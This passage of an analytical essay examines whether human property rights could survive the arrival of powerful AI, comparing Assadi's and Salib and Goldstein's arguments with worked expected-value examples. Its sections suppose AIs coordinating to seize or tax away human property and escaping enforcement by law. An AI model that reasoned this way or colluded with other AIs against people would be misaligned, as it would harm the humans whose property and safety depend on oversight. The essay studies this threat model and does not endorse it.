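Assadi's argument requires many AIs that worry about each other, but it doesn't require people to have jobs. Salib and Goldstein's argument could work with a single AI if trading with people was worth more to the AI than taking what they had. The table shows when each mechanism could protect human property.

| | Human work is worth buying | Human work is worth nothing |
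|---|---|---|
| Many AIs that fear each other | Both arguments apply | Only Assadi's applies |
| One AI, or many that act as one | Only Salib and Goldstein's applies | Neither applies |

Another difference Assadi mentions is that Salib and Goldstein take AIs' goals as given, whereas he thinks property rights would lead companies to build AIs with better ones. If a company couldn't simply take an AI's wages, it would want to build AIs that chose to pay back the cost of training them. Filan objected that a company able to do this could presumably make an AI do whatever the company wanted, and people would then hardly need the protection of property rights. Assadi expects the first AIs to be fairly easy to align but thinks the goals of later ones may drift, so property rights would serve as a second line of defence.

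### What could decide between the outcomes

Under current law, people can own property and AIs can't. The reverse rule would rely on the same visible difference between people and AIs. As with the residents and visitors whose roles never change, either rule can be stable when both sides are equally strong and fighting does more harm than the prize is worth. A rule that lets both people and AIs keep what they hold could also be stable.

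If AIs became much stronger, these rules would no longer be equally secure. Suppose AIs won 95% of fights over property. The threat of a fight would make them yield to human owners only if C were more than 19 times V. Human owners couldn't easily threaten that much harm, so a shared rule would work only if AIs faced some further harm even when they won, such as a strike by other AIs or a greater danger to their own savings. Assadi's argument may identify such a harm. A rule that let only AIs own things wouldn't need it, because people would lose most fights and so would already have a strong reason to yield.

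The speed of change affects which rule AIs learn first. If they acquired property while people could still enforce the law, a shared rule would already exist by the time they became stronger, and an AI that broke it would have to guess how the others would react. If a powerful group of AIs appeared suddenly, it might never have followed that rule, like the British settlers in Tasmania. People would probably fare best with a steady succession of AIs in which each generation expects to be replaced and none gets far ahead of the rest.

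More AIs would mean more owners with something to fear, but also more that might start taking things. Filan worried about a chain reaction, in which each AI had perhaps a 0.5% chance of seizing human property and the first seizure made others more likely. If the chances were independent, the probability of at least one AI seizing property would be 39% with 100 AIs and 92% with 500. Assadi suggested that AIs might police each other to protect the system. People steal from each other every day without destroying property rights, so the outcome would depend on whether the other AIs punished the thief or copied it.

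Better coordination could help AIs punish thieves, but it could also help them take from people safely. Suppose an AI owns assets worth 10, would gain 2 by joining other AIs in seizing human property, and thinks that joining would raise the chance of losing its own assets by 30 percentage points. It refuses, because the expected loss of 3 is greater than the gain. If AIs could reliably promise never to rob each other, the added risk might fall to 1 point and the expected loss to 0.1, so the AI would join in.

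AIs would also have to agree on whose property to take. "Humans" is an easier category to apply than "those who are bad at coordinating", and the recent state laws denying AI systems personhood already distinguish AIs from people. This distinction would be harder to use if people and AIs owned things together. For example, an AI with savings in a fund that lends to human-owned companies could lose money if somebody seized those companies. Upgraded humans and digital copies of human minds, both of which Assadi and Filan discuss, would make it less clear who counted as human.

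AIs could also let people keep legal title to their property but tax away most of its value. Salib and Goldstein note that foreign companies and immigrants cannot vote, yet few governments tax them so heavily that their property rights become worthless, because doing so would destroy the benefits of dealing with them. People who produced nothing would offer no such benefits. But unless it applied only to humans, a heavy tax on idle land or savings would also fall on retired AIs, which would give every AI that expected to retire a reason to oppose it.
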